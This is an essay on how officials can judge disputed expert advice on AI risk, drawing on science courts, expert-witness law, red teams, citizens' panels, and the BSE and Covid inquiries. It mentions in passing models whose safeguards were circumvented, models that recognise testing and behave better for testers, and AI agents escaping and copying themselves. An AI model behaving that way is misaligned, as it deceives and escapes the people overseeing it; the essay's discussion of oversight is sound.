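Officials who imagine the case against their own view will miss objections that only an opponent would know. Courts, intelligence agencies and parliaments have therefore set up procedures in which experts answer their critics in front of the people who must decide.

An outsider can learn things from such an exchange that a briefing leaves out, because the writer of a briefing chooses which objections to mention. Suppose a company's expert says that a new safeguard stops its model from helping anyone build a weapon, and an outside tester replies that people got around it by splitting the request into harmless-looking parts. The expert might answer that engineers have since fixed this, and that a second tester tried the same trick and failed. The official can then check that claim with the second tester. If the expert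 only repeats how many dangerous requests the safeguard blocks, the official can see that the objection is still unanswered, even without knowing how the safeguard works. Goldman counted this among the signs a novice can use to judge experts.

Levy warned that skill in debate can be mistaken for knowledge. A careful scientist may need a day to find the right answer to an objection.

### What listeners learn from a clash of experts

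Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, ran experiments in which 324 students answered two-choice maths problems from a college admission test. They had a minute for each problem, and they won 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. For each problem, two of the students saw the correct answer and acted as experts. One earned money whenever a listener got the problem right, and the other whenever a listener got it wrong. The listeners knew about these incentives but not which expert had which.

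When experts could only name an answer, their listeners did no better overall than students working alone, although they benefited when both experts told the truth. In another version, each expert could give reasons up to three times and respond to the other's, and the listeners read a transcript. The expert who profited from the listeners' mistakes lied every time, but the listeners still did significantly better than students working alone.

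Fines for lying also helped. A $1 fine made the experts about as truthful as a $15 one, even though the dishonest expert could earn $5.50 by fooling a typical group. Silently correcting false statements, without a fine, did not make the experts more honest. A department cannot fine its witnesses, but it can keep a record of who said what, which might deter lying much as a small fine does.

Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, found that hearing experts exchange reasons let students with weak maths scores do about as well as those with strong ones. But the students still did worse on hard problems than on easy ones, and disputes that reach a minister are usually hard.

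Research on mock juries is less encouraging. Dillon (2018), in *Expertise on Trial*, describes an experiment by Levett and Kovera in which an opposing expert pointed out flaws in the first expert's method. The jurors became more sceptical of expert evidence in general, whether or not the criticism was sound. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, reports that cross-examination does not seem to help jurors spot flawed methods either. When testimony is hard to follow, jurors tend to rely on credentials.

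The results probably differ because the students could check a reason for themselves once someone had pointed it out, while the jurors often could not. Officials can check some points in an AI dispute, such as whether a test covered what a company claims. They often cannot check other points, such as what a model's internal activity reveals about its goals. A hearing is therefore more useful if the organisers divide the dispute into points small enough to check. The experts should also argue partly in writing, so that a confident manner counts for less.

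### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. He distrusted scientific advisory committees because their members often arrived with settled opinions and did not answer to the public. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) lists his three principles: separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 Kantrowitz added cross-examination.

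A task force under President Ford turned the idea into a procedure in 1976. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, much as firms bid for contracts. Each side would list the facts it relied on, and the other would accept or challenge each one. The advocates would then question each other on the challenged statements before a panel of judges, all scientists from outside the field. The court would publish the statements both sides accepted, the judges' opinions on the others, and the questions nobody could yet answer. It would not recommend a policy.

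Critics objected to nearly every step. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter already involves values, so nobody can separate the facts from the values first. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute would probably already have a view on it. Others feared that the verdicts would silence dissenters, and compared the court to the one that tried Galileo.

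The plan failed for political reasons. In January 1977 the leaders of the main scientific societies endorsed a trial run, but that month Jimmy Carter replaced Ford, and his White House had other priorities. The governor of Minnesota then proposed a science court to settle a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the two sides never agreed to take part, and by spring 1978 the attempt had ended. Kantrowitz concluded that politicians and scientists were unwilling to create an institution they might not be able to control.

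Allan Mazur, a sociologist on the task force, later tried out parts of the procedure. *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993) describes a trial at Syracuse University on whether the fields around power lines harm health. The leading scientists on each side had testified at the same official hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur asked the two scientists who saw a danger to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists revised the list, and their opponents found it much improved. Mazur stopped there because it was already clear that the two sides could isolate the facts in dispute.

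In this and similar trials, including some that Kantrowitz ran on chemical waste and missile defence, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected. Nobody could yet settle any of the remaining disagreements, usually because the data did not exist. Judges would have had nothing to decide, so Mazur came to think that a science court did not need them. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about.

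For AI risk, the two lists are the most useful parts of Mazur's version. They would often need an extra column for data that would settle a dispute but that companies keep confidential. A minister can try to obtain those data, but has to wait for data that nobody has collected.

Mazur calls the objection about facts and values a red herring, because his referees always managed to ask factual questions separately. That is fairer for a question such as whether a given model can copy itself to another computer than for "Is AI an existential risk?", which depends on how much risk the speaker thinks is tolerable. Casper's point also holds for the choice of subject. A hearing about rogue AI agents leaves out people who think that job losses matter more, so officials should ask both sides which questions to ask.

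Every time Mazur and his colleagues tried the procedure, the side losing the policy fight wanted to take part and the side winning it had to be persuaded. An AI company content with light regulation has little reason to send its best scientist to a hearing, while campaigners who want stricter rules will usually accept at once.

### How courts screen expert witnesses

Courts often hear experts contradict each other. In American courts, each side usually hires its own. The judge decides whether a witness has enough training or experience to testify, which is a fairly easy test to pass, and then whether the witness's method is reliable enough for the jury to hear about it. Lawyers then cross-examine the experts, and the jury decides whom to believe.

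Being hired by one side can affect an expert's judgement. Saks (2023) cites an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic experts to review the same case files. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous than those who thought they were working for the defence. Experts on AI risk may be influenced in the same way.

For much of the twentieth century, many American judges asked only whether specialists generally accepted a method. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess a method's reliability themselves. It suggested they consider, among other things, whether the method can be tested, how often it gives wrong answers, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they accept it.

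Judges have struggled with this task. In a survey of 400 state judges, 88% called testability a useful guide, but only 6% clearly understood it. For error rates, the figures were 91% and 4%. One judge said they would ask whether the evidence had been "falsified", as if the term meant faked. In an experiment by Kovera and McAuliff, judges were about as likely to admit a badly designed study as a well-designed one. Judges excluded more expert evidence for about four years after the ruling, and then the rate fell back. Dillon also reports that judges who decide cases themselves are mostly no better than juries at weighing expert evidence.

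The legal philosopher Scott Brewer thinks training may not be enough to solve the problem. In a 1997 article, he considered four ways a lay judge might choose between experts. Assessing the science directly takes expertise the judge lacks. Checking for errors in general reasoning, such as self-contradiction, catches only the few mistakes a lay person would notice. A witness's manner has no known connection with whether the witness is right. Judging by credentials requires knowing which institutions to trust, and in a hard case both sides have good credentials. Brewer concludes that a non-expert choosing between sincere experts with similar credentials will do no better on average than a coin toss.

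Brewer objects to an arbitrary choice between experts even when it turns out to be right. Dillon compares it to a court that tosses a coin to decide whether a traffic light was red. The court would be right about half the time, but nobody should accept its verdict. A regulator that chose between AI experts just as arbitrarily would have the same difficulty defending its decision.

But Brewer assumes that a non-expert cannot follow any of the experts' reasons, and people often follow some of them. The students who read the exchange of reasons about maths problems did better than students who had no experts to listen to. Brewer's conclusion is more convincing for broad questions, such as the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, than for narrow ones, such as whether a company tested a safeguard in more than one language.

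Brewer would give the same person both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon replies that no judge can be trained in every field, and would instead give courts their own staff scientists, who would decide some technical questions before trial and testify during it. Caudill, Collins and Evans argue in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise* that judges should look for what scientists agree on instead of assessing the science. Specialists disagree too much about AI risk for this approach to settle which conclusions are right, but a judge or official who finds that both sides accept a premise can stop worrying about that premise.

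### Red teams and devil's advocates

Officials can appoint their own critics to hear both sides without an outside dispute. A red team attacks a plan or an analysis to find its faults. In AI, the term usually refers to people who try to make a model misbehave, but armies and intelligence agencies also use red teams to challenge their own conclusions. The team typically gets the same evidence as the original analysts, works separately, and writes up either the faults it found or a rival conclusion. The analysts reply, and a senior official reads both. A devil's advocate does a similar job alone, often by arguing for a view they do not hold.

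The best-known red team in intelligence got its main subject badly wrong. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed outside panels, which became known as Team B, to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet military power. The most influential panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet intentions. Its organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency did.

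Pipes's panel, Team B, made one reasonable criticism, that the CIA relied too much on counting weapons and assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. But it also concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and would expand its forces rapidly. It said the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviets had a new way of detecting American submarines, it suggested that they might have deployed one secretly. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had overestimated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces every year from 1974 to 1986, so the estimates that Team B had attacked as complacent were already too high.

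Debating skill seems to have played a part. In *Killing Detente* (1998), the historian Anne Hessing Cahn describes how the agency sent mostly young analysts to argue with a panel of senior, experienced figures, who overwhelmed them. The agency's estimate that year was gloomier than earlier ones. Nobody had appointed a panel that thought the agency was too alarmed, so all the pressure was toward greater alarm.

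A department could easily repeat this mistake with AI. If its policy line is reassuring and its red team consists of people who expect catastrophe, the department will probably take a more alarmed line, whatever the evidence. A team of sceptics would push an alarmed department the other way. Appointing one team of each kind and recording their predictions is safer. Checking Team B's bomber forecast in 1984, for example, would have helped show how far to trust its other judgements.

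Sincere critics also seem to work better than assigned ones. In a 2001 study by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with an assigned devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate held the assigned view. A likely reason is that people take a critic less seriously when they know that arguing is the critic's job. In a 2002 experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, genuine disagreement also did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice.

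Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. A department that cannot find anyone who disagrees with its policy should therefore appoint someone to argue against it. This is rarely necessary for AI risk, since people who sincerely disagree are easy to find.

### Lay people as the panel

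The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987. At these conferences, lay people questioned experts and wrote the findings. For each one, the board recruited about fifteen volunteers who had no stake in the subject and differed in age, education and occupation. Over two weekends, the volunteers read background material, wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts.

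The conference lasted three or four days and was open to the public. The experts answered the panel's questions in short talks, and the panel cross-questioned them. The panel then withdrew to write a report that all its members could accept, often working late into the night. The experts could correct factual errors the next morning but could not change the conclusions.

Richard Sclove, who campaigned to bring the method to the United States, credited the early conferences with influencing several decisions by the Danish parliament, including keeping genetically modified animals out of a government research programme and allowing food irradiation only for dried spices. Parliament may have had other reasons. The method had less effect elsewhere. A British conference on plant biotechnology in 1994 cautiously supported the technology, but it had little influence on policy and did not prevent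 the public row over genetically modified food a few years later.

Such panels have since discussed AI. In Britain in 2019, two citizens' juries with 36 members in total considered whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. They preferred accuracy for medical uses such as diagnosing strokes, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice. In 2024 the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends to discuss what they wanted from European AI policy.

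Both panels mainly dealt with questions of value, the kind lay people are best placed to answer. Nobody is an expert on how much accuracy a patient should give up for an explanation. A panel asked how likely AI is to escape human control would face the novice's problem in full, with only a weekend or two to prepare. The organisers also influence panels heavily, because they choose the background material and the list of experts. A panel of fifteen is too small to represent a country, and people who give up several weekends are probably unusually interested in public affairs.

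In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court in which disagreeing scientists question each other, as in Kantrowitz's version, but a randomly chosen jury of citizens makes the decision. The jury would consider facts and values together, because Pamuk thinks nobody can debate the science sensibly without knowing what it is for. A reviewer in Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* objects that many jurors would arrive with opinions and that legislators could ignore the verdict. Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?* describes a small version at the University of Minnesota, a course begun in 2018 in which students argue opposite sides of a question, such as federal investment in nuclear power, before a jury of local volunteers.

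Pamuk's design would suit a large public decision on AI, but few departments could assemble a citizens' jury for every briefing. A cheaper substitute is a panel of officials from other departments, who are lay people on AI and have no policy line on it to defend.

### A half-day hearing on one claim

A department could combine the most useful parts of these procedures in a one-morning hearing. No trial has tested the combination, though most of its steps have some evidence or experience behind them. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to require AI companies to run drills showing they can stop an escaped agent. The hearing would examine one claim: "With today's models, an AI agent that escaped from a company's test could keep running for more than a week despite the company's efforts to stop it." The claim is narrow enough for both sides to bring evidence, and the answer would affect the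 minister's decision.

The department invites two experts who believe the claim and two who doubt it. All four should hold their views sincerely, and the department should try to match the two sides in seniority and give them equal time to prepare, so that neither is outmatched as the CIA's analysts were. A fifth expert, such as a network engineer with no stake in AI policy, answers questions about how computers and networks work. Four officials from other departments sit on the panel, and the chair is an official who is not responsible for the policy. If a company refuses to come, the hearing goes ahead using its published claims, and the refusal goes on the record.

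Three weeks beforehand, each side sends up to ten factual statements in support of its view. As in Mazur's trial, the other side marks each one as accepted, disputed or too vague to judge, and the authors revise the list once. Mazur (1981) warns that experts in a dispute tend to word their positions so that nobody can clearly refute them, which is why the "too vague" mark is important. Each expert also answers these questions in writing:

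- Who pays you, and what would you gain or lose if the claim were widely believed?
- Which of your statements rest on evidence you have seen yourself, and which on someone else's account?
- What is the best evidence against your view?
- What finding in the next twelve months would change your mind?
- How likely is it, as a percentage, that the claim is true?

The chair asks both sides which disputed statements they would choose, then picks the three that matter most to the decision. The morning could then run as follows.

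| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9.30 | The chair reads out the experts' interests and the statements both sides accept |
| 9.45 | The experts debate the three disputed statements, for 35 minutes each |
| 11.30 | Break |
| 11.45 | The panel asks about anything it has not understood |
| 12.15 | The note-taker reads out the draft record, and each side corrects the account of its own view |
| 12.45 | Experts and panel members privately write down how likely they now think the claim is |
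| 13.00 | End |

For each disputed statement, one side has five minutes to present its evidence and the other has five minutes to reply. Each side then has another five minutes to respond, and the panel has the remaining 15 minutes. When an expert has not answered an objection, a panel member says so and asks for an answer. Experts who still have none can send one in writing within a week, so that those who need more time to think are not at a disadvantage. The chair moves any argument about how much risk is acceptable to a separate list.

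The note-taker records each statement with the speaker's name, the strongest objection, the reply, and whether the objection still stands, but does not name a winner. Few experts are likely to change their minds in a morning, since the adversarial collaboration of 2023 barely changed the views of people who had spent weeks on it. The chair should therefore aim for a clear list of disagreements.

The minister gets a page that lists the accepted statements above a table of the unresolved ones. The table for this claim might look like this (the findings are invented).

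| Unresolved point | Why it is unresolved | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's best agents can copy themselves to computers outside the company | A company has test results but will not publish them | A confidential copy for the government's testing institute |
| A copied agent could obtain enough computing power to run for a week | Nobody has tested this | A three-month experiment on a sealed network |
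| The company would notice the escape within a day | The experts interpret the records of past incidents differently | An unannounced drill |
| A week-long escape would be serious enough to justify a legal duty | This is a value judgement | The minister's decision |

Below the table, the officials write which of these points would change their advice. If a drill is cheap, they might recommend it whatever the answers to the first two points, because it would settle the third. If the minister were considering a ban on releasing such agents, the first two would matter much more, and the officials might advise getting the confidential results before deciding.

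The page also gives the range of the experts' probabilities before and after the hearing, and a date for checking which open points have been resolved. An expert whose written predictions have failed by then should have a little less influence at the next hearing.

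## Science advisers and official panels

Few questions are important enough to get their own hearing, so ministers hear most expert opinion through permanent channels, such as a chief scientific adviser, a committee of outside scientists or a government institute. The opinion passes through several people on the way, and each can leave something out. British public inquiries into BSE and Covid-19 have traced in detail how this happens.

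### From an expert's opinion to a minister's briefing

Officials usually start the process by writing a question. They or a senior adviser then choose a panel, which reviews the evidence and agrees on how to describe its confidence. A secretariat writes a summary, and someone uses it to brief the minister, often in a few minutes. The table follows an invented panel on AI and biological weapons through these steps.

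| Step | What happens | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Officials ask whether today's models could help a terrorist build a biological weapon | Next year's models |
| Panel | The adviser invites ten biologists and computer scientists who have advised before | People who study how terrorists work |
| Evidence | The panel reads published studies | The companies' unpublished tests |
| Wording | Seven members put the chance of serious help at 5% and three at 40%, and they settle on "unlikely" | The split |
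| Summary | "There is no evidence of misuse so far, and serious help is unlikely" | How little anyone has looked |
| Briefing | "The scientists aren't worried" | The remaining doubt |

Everyone in this example acts honestly, yet the minister comes away thinking that ten scientists see no problem. A published scale for words such as "unlikely" would have helped with the wording but not with the other steps. Reading the summary more carefully would not reveal who disagreed or what the panel never saw, so an official has to ring the panel's secretary and ask.

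### BSE and the phrase "no evidence"

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British government vets identified it in November 1986, but the agriculture ministry did not ask the chief medical officer for advice until March 1988. The disease later passed to people as variant CJD, a fatal brain disease that has killed 178 people in Britain. An inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, published its findings in October 2000.

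The British government's first panel on BSE, four scientists led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, reported in February 1989. None of the four specialised in diseases of this kind. They thought BSE had probably come from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. British people had eaten sheep for more than two centuries without apparent harm from scrapie, so the panel judged it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health". They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

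The Phillips inquiry found that, for years afterwards, people in government cited the panel's judgement as established fact and lost sight of the warning. New evidence did little to change this. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, a sign that BSE might pass to other species through food. Within days the chief medical officer declared that beef "can be eaten safely by everyone", and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of cameras.

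Ministers often said there was no evidence that BSE could harm people. This was true, but diseases of this kind take years to cause symptoms, so hardly anyone would have expected a human case by 1990 even if beef was dangerous. The lack of cases was very weak evidence that beef was safe. An official who reads that there is no evidence of some AI harm can ask whether anyone was looking for it, and whether it would have been seen by now if the danger were real.

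The BSE inquiry concluded that the government had not lied. Ministers believed the risk to humans was remote, and they were so anxious to prevent a scare that they kept reassuring people. When they announced on 20 March 1996 that BSE had probably infected humans, the public felt betrayed.

The reassurance also weakened the precautions. In November 1989 the government sensibly banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other offal from human food. But ministers played down the ban's importance for public health, and slaughterhouse staff who had heard that the danger was theoretical were not always careful. In 1995 inspectors were still finding pieces of spinal cord attached to carcasses.

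Phillips wanted committees to explain their reasoning and uncertainty in terms lay people can follow. He also wanted departments to keep enough expertise of their own to understand and evaluate the committees' advice.

### Covid-19

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in 2024 on how well the country had prepared. In passages quoted by The Independent, it found that advisory groups lacked the freedom to dissent and that ministers did not challenge the advice enough. It also found that groupthink, in which a group settles on a view because nobody questions it, often undermined the advice. The government had planned mainly for influenza. One scientist, in comments published by the Science Media Centre, thought that committee chairs should perhaps have asked whether they were answering the right questions.

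During the pandemic, most scientific advice came through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times in about two years and drew on more than 350 scientists. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, judged its advice high quality but found weaknesses at most steps between the scientists and the decisions.

Many of the government's questions required more detail than the data could support, and others were so vague that the scientists had to rewrite them first. Ministers also did not make clear what they wanted to achieve or what they had ruled out. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist, told the inquiry that modellers were slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. A panel on AI could make the same mistake if its members assumed that no minister would delay the release of a model, and so never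 studied what a delay would do.

The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, and the chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, chose the first members of SAGE. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to pick people who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller, thought the advice was less robust because researchers from two London institutions dominated the modelling group. Lucy Yardley, who helped lead the behavioural science group, said nobody had time to search more widely. Neither SAGE nor any similar body covered economics. In September 2020 a Treasury paper described a short lockdown as "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one.

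The scientists also made mistakes. The Institute for Government notes that the inquiry found Vallance and others wrong to advise against early lockdowns. According to the BBC, Vallance said scientists had been wrong to think they could use restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections.

Ministers often struggled to understand the advice they received. Helen MacNamara, then one of the most senior civil servants, said that many lacked confidence that they could understand technical material. Vallance wrote in his diary that Boris Johnson, the prime minister, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand" and "just couldn't get" doubling times. If infections double every three days, a government that waits a week faces about five times as many. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* cites modelling suggesting that locking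 down a week earlier would have led to about 23,000 fewer deaths in England in the first wave.

Politicians also confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which work out what would happen under certain conditions. In the autumn of 2020 modellers drew up worst-case scenarios that assumed no new restrictions. The government used them to help justify a second lockdown, and some politicians and newspapers then attacked the modellers because the "predictions" had not come true. Politicians and newspapers could easily misread and attack the Forecasting Research Institute's figure of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid in the same way.

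Modellers wrote explanatory papers for ministers, and two modellers worked part-time in the Cabinet Office's Covid taskforce, but the misunderstandings continued. Hallett suggests preparing a training module on core scientific and modelling concepts that governments could give to ministers and officials at the start of an emergency. However, they have least time to learn then, and AI risk may have no clear starting date. Hallett made this suggestion in the body of the report, not in its 19 formal recommendations. The UK Government (2026) focused its response on the recommendations and passed the other findings to policy teams.

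Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. This suggested that scientists were making the decisions, although ministers were also weighing the economy, politics and practical constraints. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought ministers used the phrase as a shield. The phrase also made a changing body of evidence sound like a single settled answer, and Hallett thinks it may have contributed to the abuse scientists received. The public could not check the science, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May.

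The scientists could not easily correct such misuse, because they rarely learned what ministers had done with their advice. One said that the advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole". A department that consults a panel about AI could send its members the final briefing and ask them to point out any errors.

Hallett recommended an expert register that anyone could apply to join, and prompt publication of technical advice. The government replied that it already had a register, which it would refresh in 2026, and that it would explore open applications. It said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but that a future government might hold advice back if sharing it could do harm. The earlier report had also called for red teams from outside government. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*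 reports that ministers promised to strengthen the government's own red teams but were non-committal about external ones.

### What kind of advice to give

Vallance told the inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", which does not specify what the advice should contain. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for a scientist. Pure scientists publish their findings and leave others to use them. Science arbiters answer decision-makers' factual questions, such as whether a safeguard withstood a particular attack. Issue advocates argue for one option, such as a ban on releasing a type of model. Honest brokers set out a wide range of options, including some the government has not considered, and explain what each would probably lead to.

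Pielke thinks the arbiter's role suits cases where people share a goal and scientists can tell them how to reach it. For example, everyone in the path of a tornado wants to know where it will go. In disputes like the one over abortion, which no scientific finding would settle, he wants scientists to be either honest brokers or open advocates. He is most critical of scientists who push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

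SAGE worked mainly as an arbiter. The drawback is that an arbiter may never examine an option nobody asks about, as the late modelling of lockdowns shows. Hallett's proposal that advisory bodies give ministers a "menu of options" would move them towards honest brokering. Pielke thinks committees are better at this than individuals, since one person is unlikely to know all the options or be fair to them. But a committee still has to choose which options to include. An AI panel that left out halting development, or doing nothing, would influence the decision before the minister saw the list. Officials can ask which options a panel dropped and why.

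AI risk contains both of Pielke's kinds of dispute. An arbiter can help with whether an escaped agent could copy itself to other computers, because nearly everyone would want to know that. How much risk to accept for the sake of new medicines is the other kind of dispute. An adviser who thinks the danger is urgent may find it irresponsible to present the options as equally good. Such an adviser can openly recommend one, as long as the minister also hears the other options.

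### One agreed view or published dissent

SAGE's official written advice was its minutes, which gave a single agreed view, as a 2010 review of the swine flu response had recommended. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended this practice to the inquiry. He said that if the two chief advisers had given the prime minister a range of opinions, the prime minister would have asked which one to listen to and then relied on one person's view. An agreed view is one way to spare a minister this novice/two-expert problem.

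Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part, objected that a single view gives ministers too few options and steers them towards one course of action. The minutes left out minority opinions. Whitty replied that the advisers described the range of views when they spoke to the prime minister, and that officials could watch the meetings. Hallett pointed out that the spoken briefings helped only those who heard them or read a note of them, and that it was unclear whether officials felt able to challenge the minutes. She concluded that agreed advice had worked well on balance, but that minutes should state how confident the group is and explain what it is unsure about. SAGE did this only occasionally, and Whitty agreed that it should have done so more thoroughly from the start.

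A submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that people have misunderstood what "consensus" means for SAGE, whose task is to give a clear and accurate account of current knowledge. It says publishing the advice is the best defence against groupthink, because other scientists can then explain any errors in it. This works well only if those scientists can see the evidence as well as the conclusion, and they often can't when the evidence belongs to an AI company.

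*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how report authors for the IPCC, the international climate panel, reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. Where they can't agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty and may set out alternative interpretations or attach dissenting comments.

Even so, seeking agreement can hide the worst outcomes. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start to flow much faster, because the science did not yet allow the authors to agree on a figure. The report mentioned the omission, but many readers saw only the range. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) and urged the panel to say more about unlikely but severe possibilities. In 2021 the IPCC said it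 could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100. An AI panel that published only what all its members accepted would probably leave out loss of control for the same reason.

When a panel publishes dissent, a minister may give one dissenter the same weight as nineteen colleagues, and an industry can use a few dissenters to make a settled question look open, as tobacco companies did. Stating in the summary how many people hold each view, and why, reduces both dangers. The invented panel on biological weapons could have written: "Seven of ten members put the chance near 5%. The other three put it near 40% because they expect the models to make up for an attacker's lack of training. The companies' unpublished tests would help settle this."

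### Two international panels on AI

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is the nearest equivalent to the IPCC's reports. Governments commissioned it at a summit in Britain in 2023. The first full edition, published in January 2025, drew on 96 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries and by international organisations. The second came out in February 2026. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies.

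The International AI Safety Report usually describes disagreement by saying what different groups of experts think. On jobs, the 2026 edition explains that some economists expect new jobs to make up for lost ones, while others expect much lower employment and wages. On loss of control, the 2025 edition reported that some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it severe enough to deserve attention. An official learns from this that all three views are respectable, but not how many experts hold each one. The jobs example also does not show which premise divides the economists.

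On the pace of progress, the 2026 edition describes different futures instead of different camps. By 2030 progress could slow down or stop, carry on at its current rate, or accelerate sharply if AI starts to speed up AI research. This is a good way to brief a minister because each path can have its own plan and warning signs. METR's November findings would count as evidence for sharp acceleration. But a yearly report can't keep up with such findings, and the 2026 edition appeared five months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

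Bommasani thinks the report does well at gathering evidence, but that this is different from getting scientists to agree on it. In 2025 he could find no established process for reaching scientific consensus on AI policy. He wants NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, to start one, with pilots modelled on the IPCC. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI companies for funding, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this. Many attendees have also never studied the risks in question, so a consensus at NeurIPS would be more informative about how AI systems work than about whether governments could control them.

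The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, despite American objections. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly asked the panel for a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it.

The panel gives countries without AI companies or testing institutes some advice that does not come from Washington, Beijing or a company. It offers much less on the evidence that matters most, because it cannot make companies hand over test results, and most of the leading companies are in a country that voted against its membership. Its forty members, who come from many countries, may also agree only on cautious wording. A British or American official will therefore probably learn more from the panel about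 AI's effects around the world than about the newest models.

### A government that tests the models itself

Britain has gone further than commissioning summaries. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to some leading models before their release. They measure how much models can help with cyberattacks, whether people can get around the models' safeguards, and whether models can copy themselves. The institute provides the in-house expertise that Phillips recommended, on a much larger scale.

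The institute lets officials check some company claims without relying on the company. If a developer says that its model refuses to help with weapons, the institute's staff can try to make it help. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, stated that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested, though some systems took far more work than others. Officials also gain colleagues who can judge whether the methods in METR's reports make sense.

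A test that finds nothing wrong is harder to interpret than one that finds a problem. Suppose an AI agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. Testers who give it 300 tasks have a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999 to the power of 300). If customers then give the agent a million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times a day. Testers can improve their odds by choosing the tasks most likely to cause trouble, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that some models can now tell when they are being tested. Such a model might behave better for testers than for customers.

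Testing a model can't answer every question in an AI risk argument. METR needed Anthropic's internal records as well as its models to estimate how much AI was speeding up research. No test can show what models will do in three years, whether a law would work or how much risk is acceptable. The institute also relies on companies' cooperation, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September. An official who reads that the institute "tests leading models" should ask which models, for how long, and whether the testers had a version without safeguards.

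The institute's position inside government is a further problem. Hallett criticised Northern Ireland's arrangement, in which the chief medical officer both advised ministers and helped to run the health department, and recommended making the role independent. The AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser. This lets someone who knows the tests explain them directly to the prime minister, but it leaves fewer people in between who might question the interpretation.

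The UK Government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) presents the institute's work to the public as "visible proof" of the country's commitment to responsible AI. The results can both inform and reassure people, but officials should be wary of that combination after BSE. One safeguard would be to publish the institute's findings on a fixed date, whether or not they suit the government.

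### How much evidence to require

Panels and testers produce evidence, but someone still has to decide how much is enough to act on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by the AI researchers Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, accepts that evidence is indispensable but argues that too high a standard leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, are harder to count than others, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. New kinds of harm have no past records to study. Researchers also tend to notice harms to people like themselves. A minister who acts only on strong evidence will therefore deal with the risks that are easiest to study, which may not be the largest.

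Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research for decades, knowing that the delay protected their sales. This doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence about AI is stalling, and the researchers don't claim it does. They propose that governments start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering models, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

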